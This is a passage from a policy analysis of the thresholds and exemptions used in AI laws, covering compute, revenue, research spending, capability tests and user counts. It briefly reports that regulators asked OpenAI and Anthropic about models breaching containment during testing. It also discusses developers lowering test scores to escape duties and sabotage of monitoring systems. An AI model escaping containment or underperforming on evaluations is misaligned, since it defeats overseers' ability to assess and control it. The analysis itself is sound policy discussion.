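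Laws count these later stages differently. The EU adds up all the computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for everything else would exceed 10^25 under the EU's method but stay below it under Heim and Koessler's. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a "derivative" of the original if it used less. The EU's approach suits the way companies now train models, but it doesn't capture differences in how much ability developers get from the same number of operations.

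Users can also get more out of a model by spending more computation when they run it. The model can reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. If it solves a hard programming problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers straight away might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. None of the training thresholds Ansari reviews imposes any duty based on the extra computation used to answer. A developer might not know about this computation, because someone else may be running the model.

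Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded, and the user has to pay for each one. But an attacker who needs to break into a system only once can see which attempt worked, and may be willing to pay for 60. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine first but aren't enough on their own.

### Thresholds that follow the largest model

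A frontier-connected threshold rises with the compute used to train the largest model so far. It might, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and almost certainly no more than a few dozen. A regulator could use that estimate to plan its staffing.

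The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table starts from Grok 4's training compute and assumes that this growth continues and that the compute required for a given ability falls tenfold a year.

| Year | Largest model | Threshold at a tenth of it | Compute required for an ability that took 10^26 at the start |
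|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 10^24 |

A model trained with 10^26 operations is above the threshold in year 0 and below it in year 1, although the model has not changed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this the "moving target problem". By year 2, a new developer could build an equally dangerous model with less than a thousandth of the threshold compute.

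This kind of threshold has the same flaw as market share, because it depends on what other companies do. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold, and competitors that had changed nothing could become exempt. If a developer's largest rival kept its training compute secret, the developer would also find it hard to tell whether the law applied to its own models.

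There is still a reasonable argument for following the frontier. Nobody has had time to study the newest and largest models, so they are the most likely to have unexpected abilities. By the time a model is two years old, researchers may know its weaknesses and companies may have defences against its misuse. For this reason, Heim and Koessler put models beyond the current frontier first among those a threshold should cover.

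But familiarity doesn't make a dangerous model safe. A legislature could keep old models covered by applying each rise in the threshold only to models trained afterwards. That would solve the problem in the second row of the table for the original model, but would still exempt a new model that was just as dangerous.

### Should the EU raise its threshold?

The EU has been discussing a higher threshold since at least July 2025. That month, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising it and adding a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider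 simplification of digital law.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, 2026). The July amendments to the AI Act did not change the threshold, and Ansari still listed it as 10^25 in September.

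Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would have removed most of the models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate of training compute, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that level. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, would have dropped out, and so would two models from the French company Mistral.

The best argument for a higher threshold is that people have used GPT-4 since 2023 and it has not caused a catastrophe. But a threshold that exempts GPT-4 would also exempt a new model trained with the same number of operations, which could be far more capable. If the compute required for a given ability has fallen threefold a year, a developer using 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 can train a model that would have required about 5.7 × 10^26 in 2023. If it has fallen tenfold a year, the 2023 equivalent is 2.1 × 10^28 operations.

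The Commission could keep the current threshold for new models and exempt old ones individually when it accepts their developers' evidence that they are harmless. If it raises the threshold instead, it will have to rely more on designating dangerous models below it. That would require clear criteria for systemic risk, which the same internal note listed as lower-priority work for 2026.

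## Should revenue or research spending decide who is exempt?

A model's training compute doesn't show whether its developer can afford the duties that come with crossing a threshold, so legislators often add a financial test. People defend such tests because small firms may lack the money to comply, and because a firm's finances may indicate how much danger its models pose. A test can work well for sparing small firms but badly for identifying dangerous models, or the reverse.

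Ability to comply is a matter of arithmetic. If a set of duties costs C a year, and a legislature thinks no firm should have to spend more than a proportion p of its revenue on them, the revenue threshold should be

C/p.

If the duties cost $5 million and a firm should spend no more than 1% of its revenue on them, the threshold is $500 million in revenue. If the limit is 5%, the threshold falls to $100 million. Cheaper duties justify a much lower threshold. For example, if reporting incidents costs $50,000, a 1% limit puts the threshold at $5 million.

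A threshold indicates danger only if it separates risky models from harmless ones. Suppose two firms train identical models, and one earns $600 million from its model while the other earns $60 million. The first probably has more users and may contribute more to aggregate harm such as fraud, but an attacker could use either model to cause the same catastrophe.

### What revenue measures

The venture capital firm a16z makes the fullest case for revenue. Appenzeller and Perault argue that a company earns a lot only after it has released a product and found customers, so a revenue test exempts researchers until people are using their work. By then the company can hire lawyers and auditors.

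They also think revenue is easier to measure than the cost of training. For the model that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the related research by both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A regulator could defend either figure, or many in between, as the cost of training. Revenue is less ambiguous, and most companies already calculate it for their tax returns and investors.

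The firm has a stake in this argument because it invests in AI start-ups, which would save money under a high revenue threshold. Appenzeller describes sitting in their board meetings while they struggle with regulation. This stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may explain why Appenzeller and Perault mention far higher thresholds with apparent approval, including a Texas proposal for $100 billion. That threshold would exempt even Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of $65 billion by mid-2026.

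In a16z's interview, Appenzeller and Perault complain that even a $500 million revenue threshold can cover a start-up. They know of a company with few employees that reached that annual rate in about 15 months, and they object to grouping it with Google. But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford $5 million of compliance, however few people it employs. Their better point is that revenue isn't spare cash. A developer with $500 million in sales may be spending $2 billion on chips and have to raise money from investors to pay for anything else.

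*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written while California's legislature was completing the bill, criticizes the revenue test for a different reason. It argues that if lawmakers fear what a powerful model can do, the developer's income is irrelevant, because such a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The article accepts that exempting small firms could stop the law from protecting incumbents, but it treats the exemption as a political compromise. It also considers the bill's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size, so it is criticizing the law's logic rather than arguing that more firms should be covered.

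The article also objects that SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital groups and retailers. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately have the full duties, which gives it a reason to license another company's model instead. The article concedes that nearly all of them would license one anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult.

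This objection works only if revenue is supposed to indicate risk. A supermarket's grocery sales don't indicate how dangerous its AI model is, but they can pay for an audit as well as chatbot subscriptions can. Company-wide revenue is the better measure of ability to comply. It is also easier to check than AI revenue. When a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price by 10%, its accountants could reasonably count the extra 10%, the whole price or something in between as AI revenue.

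The part on thresholds in Weil, Arnold and colleagues' *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), written by Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, favours compute combined with other measures over tests of the developer. They argue that the special problems of general-purpose models come from the models themselves, while the companies that build them vary considerably. They would still let a law exempt small businesses explicitly, or give them fewer duties, after compute has determined which models are in scope. Compute would then stand in for risk, and a separate exemption would deal with cost.

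### The case for research spending

A revenue test would exempt a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars but not yet sold anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a test based on spending instead. Its sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay of relying on last year's figures, although a regulator may struggle to prove what a company plans.

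Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation because the law would apply to a company and all its risky activities, instead of to particular models. Banking law often works this way. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A drug changes little after the factory ships it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. They think AI developers are more like banks.

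A law that examines models one by one could miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the developer's models. Or a developer might have one model that can carry out long tasks by itself but knows little biology, and a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens. The two might be fairly safe separately but dangerous together.

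Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found. This is a good reason to place the duties on the company, but they could still apply to any company that has trained one model above a compute threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step.

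They argue for spending as the trigger because it changes more slowly than technology. The leading companies stay much the same from year to year, and legislators without technical backgrounds can follow the companies' budgets more easily than their training methods. A high threshold would also spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

Research spending is a reasonable sign that a company can pay for compliance. Duties costing $5 million would add only 0.5% to a laboratory's $1 billion research budget. Spending also helps identify which developers will reach new abilities first, since that usually takes a great deal of money. It works much less well once falling training costs let other developers copy those abilities for a few million dollars, because their spending will be far below a $1 billion threshold.

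Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategy, according to The Business Times' *China's Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* (2026). The proposal, which predates that job, would put duties on companies like OpenAI while exempting most of their smaller competitors.

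### Anthropic's combination

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, combines three measures in a policy framework it published in June. A developer would be covered if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a test of capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

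Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic would be covered, since its annualised revenue is about 130 times the $500 million revenue threshold. The duties could still give it an advantage over some competitors. If they cost $20 million a year, they would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its revenue, but a company that had just reached the threshold would spend 4%. Competitors below both financial thresholds would pay nothing.

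By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as early and private. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

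The investor David Sacks objected to the bill's 10^25 threshold, writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If the bill keeps the framework's financial tests, though, a start-up could train a model ten times that size and remain exempt until its revenue or research budget was very large.

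Sacks may still be right about "eventually", because AI revenue is growing much faster than inflation. Exame's *Moonshot AI, do chatbot Kimi, capta US$ 2 bilhões e quadruplica valuation* (2026) reported in May that the Chinese developer MiniMax had annual revenue of $79 million. By August, MiniMax's annualised revenue was $800 million and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was at $1.6 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). But a company with that much revenue can probably afford to comply, so applying the duties to it is hardly unfair to small firms.

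The framework's larger gap is that it has no lower tier. A developer below its financial thresholds would have no duties, not even the basic ones that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act impose, so a mistake in setting those thresholds would matter more.

### "And" or "or"

A law with two thresholds can cover firms that exceed either one, which exempts only firms below both, or cover only firms that exceed both, which exempts any firm below at least one. This choice can matter more than the dollar figures, as it does for three imaginary developers that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

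- A laboratory has no sales and spends $2 billion a year on AI research.
- A retailer has $50 billion in annual revenue, none of it from AI. It has spent $200 million on AI in the past three years, mostly to train one model for its own use.
- An open-weight developer earned $300 million last year, all from AI. Its AI spending over the past three years was $100 million, $400 million and $600 million.

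The table shows who would have the full duties, or the large-developer duties in the case of the FRONTIER Act.

| Financial test | Laboratory | Retailer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue above $500 million (the three states) | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| AI revenue above $500 million **and** AI research above $1 billion a year | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI revenue above $500 million **or** AI research above $1 billion a year (Anthropic) | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
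| Company revenue above $50 million **and** AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months (FRONTIER Act) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Company revenue above $500 million **or** AI research above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

If the exemption is meant to spare firms that can't afford to comply, the last test is the most sensible. A firm can pay for an audit with money from customers or investors, so it should be exempt only if it lacks both. An "and" test exempts the laboratory because it has no customers, even though $5 million in compliance costs would add only 0.25% to its research budget. The open-weight developer is a closer case, since the same costs would take about 1.7% of its revenue.

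None of the tests is a good way to identify dangerous models. The three models could be equally dangerous, yet the test in the second row exempts all three, and each of the others exempts some and covers the rest. The FRONTIER Act's test covers the open-weight developer, but only because it adds up three years of spending and sets a low revenue threshold. If the developer had spent $150 million less, it would have been exempt too, even with the same model.

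### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI is an example of a developer whose model advanced faster than its sales. It had about 300 staff when it released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The Business Times reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. Moonshot's annualised revenue was $200 million in April and $300 million in June. People familiar with the company told reporters that annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August and that Moonshot hoped to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

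These figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so $25 million of sales in one month becomes $300 million. The state laws instead use actual revenue from the previous calendar year. Moonshot's revenue for 2025 was almost certainly below $500 million, given its annualised revenue the following April. Its Kimi K3, one of the world's best models, is already available to download. If training Kimi K3 took more than 10^26 operations and the state laws apply to Moonshot, the company would have only the basic duties for the rest of 2026.

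Moonshot's status in 2027 depends on its autumn sales. If its annualised revenue rose steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion at the end of December, it would earn about $500 million in those four months alone and pass the states' threshold. If the annualised figure stayed at $1 billion, those months would bring in about $333 million, and the year's total could fall on either side of the threshold. Kimi K3's capabilities would be the same in both cases. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify whether "annual" revenue means the last calendar year or the current rate, and the choice could move the start of Moonshot's duties by several months.

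Moonshot would easily pass the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, but its spending is harder to judge. The company raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026, according to Exame, but that figure doesn't show whether it has spent $1 billion.

Revenue may also understate how widely people use an open-weight model, because other companies can sell access to it. Kimi K3's licence requires commercial hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot was seeking a 30% share of revenue from large cloud companies. On those terms, a host with $1 billion in sales would add $300 million to Moonshot's revenue, while a developer that let everyone host its model for free would earn nothing from the same use.

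### Stopping a group from dividing itself

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have affiliate rules, which stop a company with $1.2 billion in revenue from escaping a $500 million threshold by splitting into three subsidiaries with $400 million each. Anthropic's scope provisions don't mention affiliates, so a law based on those provisions would need to add an affiliate rule.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few companies to escape regulation by splitting themselves up. Courts can already ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners in some cases ("piercing the veil"), and banking and labour law have their own tests for treating related companies as one. A suspicious reorganisation would also be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier.

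The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a controlling owner that way. Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns without an intermediary. That is probably a drafting slip, and a court might refuse to read it so narrowly, but Congress could fix it by adding "directly or". The bill's definitions also don't specify what control means. If a large technology company owns 40% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips, lawyers could argue for years about whether the two are affiliates.

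Affiliate rules can also make a small developer count as a large one as soon as a large company buys it. If the retailer in the table bought a frontier start-up with $10 million in revenue, the start-up would have the full duties under the state laws. That is reasonable as a test of ability to comply, because the new owner can pay, but the purchase would not make any model more dangerous.

Affiliate rules don't cover independent companies that only trade with each other. *More on SB 53* warns that a revenue threshold can favour large buyers that leave the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. A bank could license a model from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, and neither company would face the full duties. a16z similarly expects some developers to outsource training to stay below cost thresholds.

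### Counting what a private or foreign firm spends

Research spending is harder to measure than revenue because accountants can record the same payment in different ways. If a developer pays $900 million for chips that it expects to last five years, its accounts may show a cost of $180 million a year, which would keep it well below a $1 billion threshold for years. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts paid or incurred for AI development, however the company records them. But if the developer uses half the chips to train models and half to answer customers' questions, someone still has to decide how much of the $900 million was for development.

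The bill also counts spending on any kind of AI, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only work on broadly capable models. A carmaker that spent $950 million on self-driving software and $60 million on a frontier model would meet the bill's spending test, even though the bill doesn't regulate self-driving software.

The definition of spending also includes security and evaluation, which gives developers a reason to cut them. A developer that has spent $990 million could avoid the large-developer duties by cancelling a $20 million safety test. Congress could remove this incentive by excluding security and evaluation from the total.

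Listed companies publish audited accounts, but many AI developers are private. The FRONTIER Act would make private developers disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of them, but only when they register as large frontier developers. A company that wrongly considered itself too small wouldn't register, so the regulator would have no filing to check. A better rule would require every developer above the compute threshold to submit an audited statement of its revenue and AI spending each year, which would cost little compared with the full duties.

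Revenue and spending thresholds are also harder to apply to foreign developers. An American regulator can't easily demand accounts from a company in Beijing that has no US office, even though people in the United States can download its open-weight models. Dollar figures may also understate the work a foreign developer does. If engineers cost half as much in one country, a laboratory there can hire the same team for half the recorded spending. If a government lends it a computing centre free of charge, the laboratory may record no spending on computing, though its training compute is the same as if it had paid for the chips.

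## Can exemptions depend on a model's capabilities, its number of users or its likely harm?

Compute, revenue and spending are fairly easy to record, but legislators care about them mostly as signs of danger or of ability to pay. A law could instead base exemptions on what a model can do, how many people use it, or how much harm it is likely to cause. A model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A specialised biology model might have only a few hundred users and still help someone design a pathogen, while a chatbot with ordinary capabilities might have millions of teenage users.

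### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold exempts models that score below a certain level on tests, which the developer or an outside evaluator can run once the model exists. This kind of threshold suits catastrophic harm best, because a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do, however few users it has.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to having an exemption based on capabilities. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition is relative, an older model can stop meeting it when the leading models improve, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

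Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how a regulator could measure this. Theirs is one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published to inform the Act's enforcement. They collected the results of more than 30 models on four public tests and used a statistical method to find the weights that best capture the differences between the models:

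| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, the regulator multiplies each result (as a fraction, so 66% is 0.66) by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. As an example, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model with 66%, 42%, 60% and 85% on the four tests would score 0.90 and be exempt. If it got 45% instead of 42% on the science test, it would score 1.00 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

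The formula measures general ability, not danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the tests have to match the ability being assessed, and that programming tests, for example, would be little use for assessing a model's abilities in biology.

### The EU's power to designate a model

When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the model's number of parameters, training data, test results, input and output types, and number of business and individual users. *Recital 111*, in the Commission's online guide to the Act, describes the decision as an overall assessment, so no criterion has a fixed weight. Elsewhere the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

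The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power on a model below the threshold. The Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should become public unless trade secrets prevent it. The scientific panel has existed only since June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no designation. It reports that officials told the panel about their first enforcement actions and that the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work.

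The protein-design model ESM3 shows why the Commission's power to designate models may be hard to use. ESM3's work with biological sequences counts in favour of designation, but the Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* explains that the Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3's training took about ten times that many operations. But the model takes in and produces descriptions of proteins, not human language, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what they exclude.

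The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 anyway. The paper recommends this, along with rewriting the guidelines, as the quickest remedy. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate specialised models directly would be more robust but would take much longer. Until one of these changes happens, the power to correct the compute threshold probably doesn't cover the kind of small model that critics of compute thresholds worry about most.

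### Having to test to learn whether testing is required

Suppose a law exempts developers from testing for dangerous abilities if their models have none. A developer would have to run the tests to find out whether it was exempt, so the exemption would save it no work. Similarly, the Food and Drug Administration had to do a full risk assessment before it could call a dye's risk trivial. Worse, under such a law, a developer that never tested could truthfully say that it knew of no dangerous ability.

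A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so it can tell whether the model will cross a compute threshold. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that they will meet it. A developer can tell when those two weeks start if the threshold is a number of operations, but not if it depends on tests that haven't been run.

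The usual answer is to test in two stages, with a cheap screen for every model and expensive tests only for those that exceed its threshold. The screen can be training compute or a cheap test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest starting with MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway. A model that scores below 65% would be exempt. The rest would take science and mathematics tests, with suggested minimums of 40% and 45%, and only models that clear those would move to longer exercises in programming and machine-learning research. As a guide, no test should cost more than $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days.

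Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 300 models a year, screening one costs $1,000, and fully testing one for dangerous abilities costs $300,000. Fully testing every model would cost $90 million. If the screen flags 30 models for full testing, the total would be $9.3 million, about 90% less. If the screen catches 95% of the dangerous models and the full tests catch 80% of those that reach them, the two stages together would catch 76%, compared with 80% if every model were fully tested. Most of the missed models would be missed by the full tests rather than the screen.

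The 95% figure is optimistic for specialised models. ESM3 couldn't be tested on MMLU-Pro because it can't process the questions. A regulator could partly fix this by also asking every developer whether it trained its model on biological sequences, which would take almost no effort to answer.

### Tests that miss abilities

A model may do badly on a test because the evaluator used it badly. For example, an evaluator who gives a programming model no way to run its code will underestimate it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore specify the test method in detail, including the tools a model gets in the programming exercises.

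A developer might also want a low score. In the earlier example, losing three percentage points on one science test was enough to make a model exempt. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score hurts a developer's reputation, since companies use the same tests in their advertising. That should deter a company selling a general-purpose chatbot. It would do less to deter a developer that could save $5 million a year in compliance costs, or one whose customers care about something the tests don't measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid developers to train models on the test questions, whether to raise the score or lower it. If the regulator used the developer's stated method and got a much higher score, the regulator's score would count.

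For that, the regulator needs access to the model and people who can test it. A European Commission regulation now sets out how the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and choose independent experts to help evaluate it.

Tests also become outdated. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the programming test might already be too easy to distinguish the leading models, and they recommended revising the tests and the threshold every six months. Because the Act's standard is relative, each revision would normally raise the threshold and exempt some models that were above the old one.

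A developer may test a model properly, find no dangerous capabilities and still be wrong, because users later give it better tools or more time to reason. Completing a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right way to prompt it. A test that reveals a dangerous capability is therefore a good reason to impose duties, while a test that finds none is a weaker reason to exempt the developer from all of them.

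Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory incident reports as a reward for testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This avoids the circularity, because the developer has to test the model to get the exemption. But incident reports are most useful for revealing harms that nobody thought to test for, so tests may be a poor substitute for them.

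### Counting users

Several rules already use the number of users as a threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Labels and a free detection tool for AI-made images, video and audio |
| China's draft rules on human-like chatbots, December 2025 | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | A security assessment |
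| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Closer supervision of the largest online platforms and search engines |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market, which counts towards designation |

The Digital Services Act's figure is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission can adjust it if the population changes substantially. The threshold is therefore partly based on share, but the share is of all the people a platform could affect rather than of the market, so a platform with 50 million users would not become exempt just because its rivals grew.

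Exemptions based on the number of users suit harms that are small for each person but add up across many people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. If a chatbot tends to argue for one side of a political question and persuades only one user in 1,000, it still changes 100,000 minds if it has 100 million users. The model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. Röttger and colleagues don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think the smaller harms are almost certainly happening already.

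It isn't clear whether wide use alone can make a model a systemic risk under the AI Act. A recital mentions "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* treats high-impact capabilities as essential, which would exclude a popular model of modest ability. The Act's duties for systemic-risk models might also be poorly suited to the harms that come from wide use. For example, protecting a model from theft doesn't reduce its political bias, although Röttger and colleagues point out that a developer could include tests for bias in the risk reports it has to write.

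An exemption based on the number of users also needs a definition of a user. Röttger and colleagues would count people who send a model more than a minimum number of requests in a month. They would leave out people who only see a model's output, such as readers of an article it wrote, because otherwise nearly everyone online would count as a user of every major model. This definition makes counting possible, but it omits some of the people a model may harm. For example, a hiring model might reject 50,000 applicants but have only one user, the employer.

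Companies that run models can easily count registered users and can estimate the number of unregistered ones from internet addresses. The figures are less reliable when a company sells access to software makers, because one account may belong to an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's owner report as well, and accept some double counting. They reject surveys because people who use ChatGPT rarely know which model version they are using.

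### Character.AI's users and revenue

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters and AI companions, had many users relative to its revenue. In 2025 its chief executive said it had about 20 million monthly users and forecast annualised revenue of about $50 million by the end of the year. That was $2.50 per user, and a tenth of the revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, which could still be nearly two million people.

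A firm with modest revenue can therefore have a very large number of vulnerable users, and a revenue threshold would miss it. User thresholds would have given mixed results. Character.AI was well above the one million users set by California's SB 942, but that law deals with labelling images, video and audio, so it would have done little about what a chatbot told a distressed teenager. The company had 20 million users worldwide, so it couldn't have met the EU's threshold of 45 million users in the EU. The Chinese draft, written for this kind of service, would have covered a company with one two-hundredth as many users. It also required an assessment when a company launched such a service, so even a new service wouldn't have been exempt.

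The number of users is a poor measure of how vulnerable they are. Suppose a general chatbot has 20 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them a year, while a companion app for lonely teenagers has 500,000 users and seriously harms one in 1,000. The chatbot harms 200 people a year and the app harms 500, but a threshold of one million users would cover only the chatbot. A legislature could set a lower threshold for children, say 10,000 users under 18, but a company that never asked its users' ages could report that it had none.

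A law can also have no threshold. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, applies to operators of any size. This is easier to justify when the duties are inexpensive to meet, such as having a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

### Models whose users nobody can count

Since people other than the developer run the copies of an open-weight model, Röttger and colleagues would get its user figures from the companies that host it. Each host above a minimum size would report its monthly users for every model it offers, and the regulator would add up the figures. Röttger and colleagues expect the minimum to be in the thousands of users, which would mean reports from hundreds of hosts. The total would affect a model's classification only once it reached millions of users.

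The minimum for hosts is itself a de minimis exemption, and it could exempt too much. If the minimum were 5,000 users, then 1,000 hosts with 3,000 users each could serve three million people without filing a report. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large hosts to serve most users, in which case the gap in reporting would be small.

They also leave out people who run a model privately on their own computers, because there are probably too few of them to affect the total. That is reasonable for bias, but it leaves out the people who matter most for catastrophic harm, since someone planning an attack has good reason to run a private copy that no company can monitor.

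User counts are also known only after a model is released. If an open-weight model passes five million users eight months after release, the regulator can tell the developer to test it and write a risk report, but the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could still add safeguards or withdraw it.

A threshold set in the millions of users would exempt a model that only its developer's staff use. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a private copy, but 2,000 employees would still fall far below the threshold. The European Commission reports that in autumn 2026 its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment. A model can do that during testing, before it has any customers. Ansari adds that the AI Act's carve-outs for internal deployment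 make it harder to govern what happens after a model's training. A law that applied only once a model had enough users would impose no duties on its developer before release, even if the model was the most capable in the world.

### Likely harm

The economic condition for an exemption uses expected harm, so in principle this measure suits both aggregate and catastrophic harm. But someone has to estimate expected harm before the duties apply, and there is little experience on which to base an estimate for a catastrophe.

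American laws and bills use the figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage only to define catastrophic risk, not to exempt anyone. A large frontier developer whose model could do at most $900 million of damage would still have to publish a framework. A developer whose model could kill thousands would have no duties if it had used too little compute to be covered.

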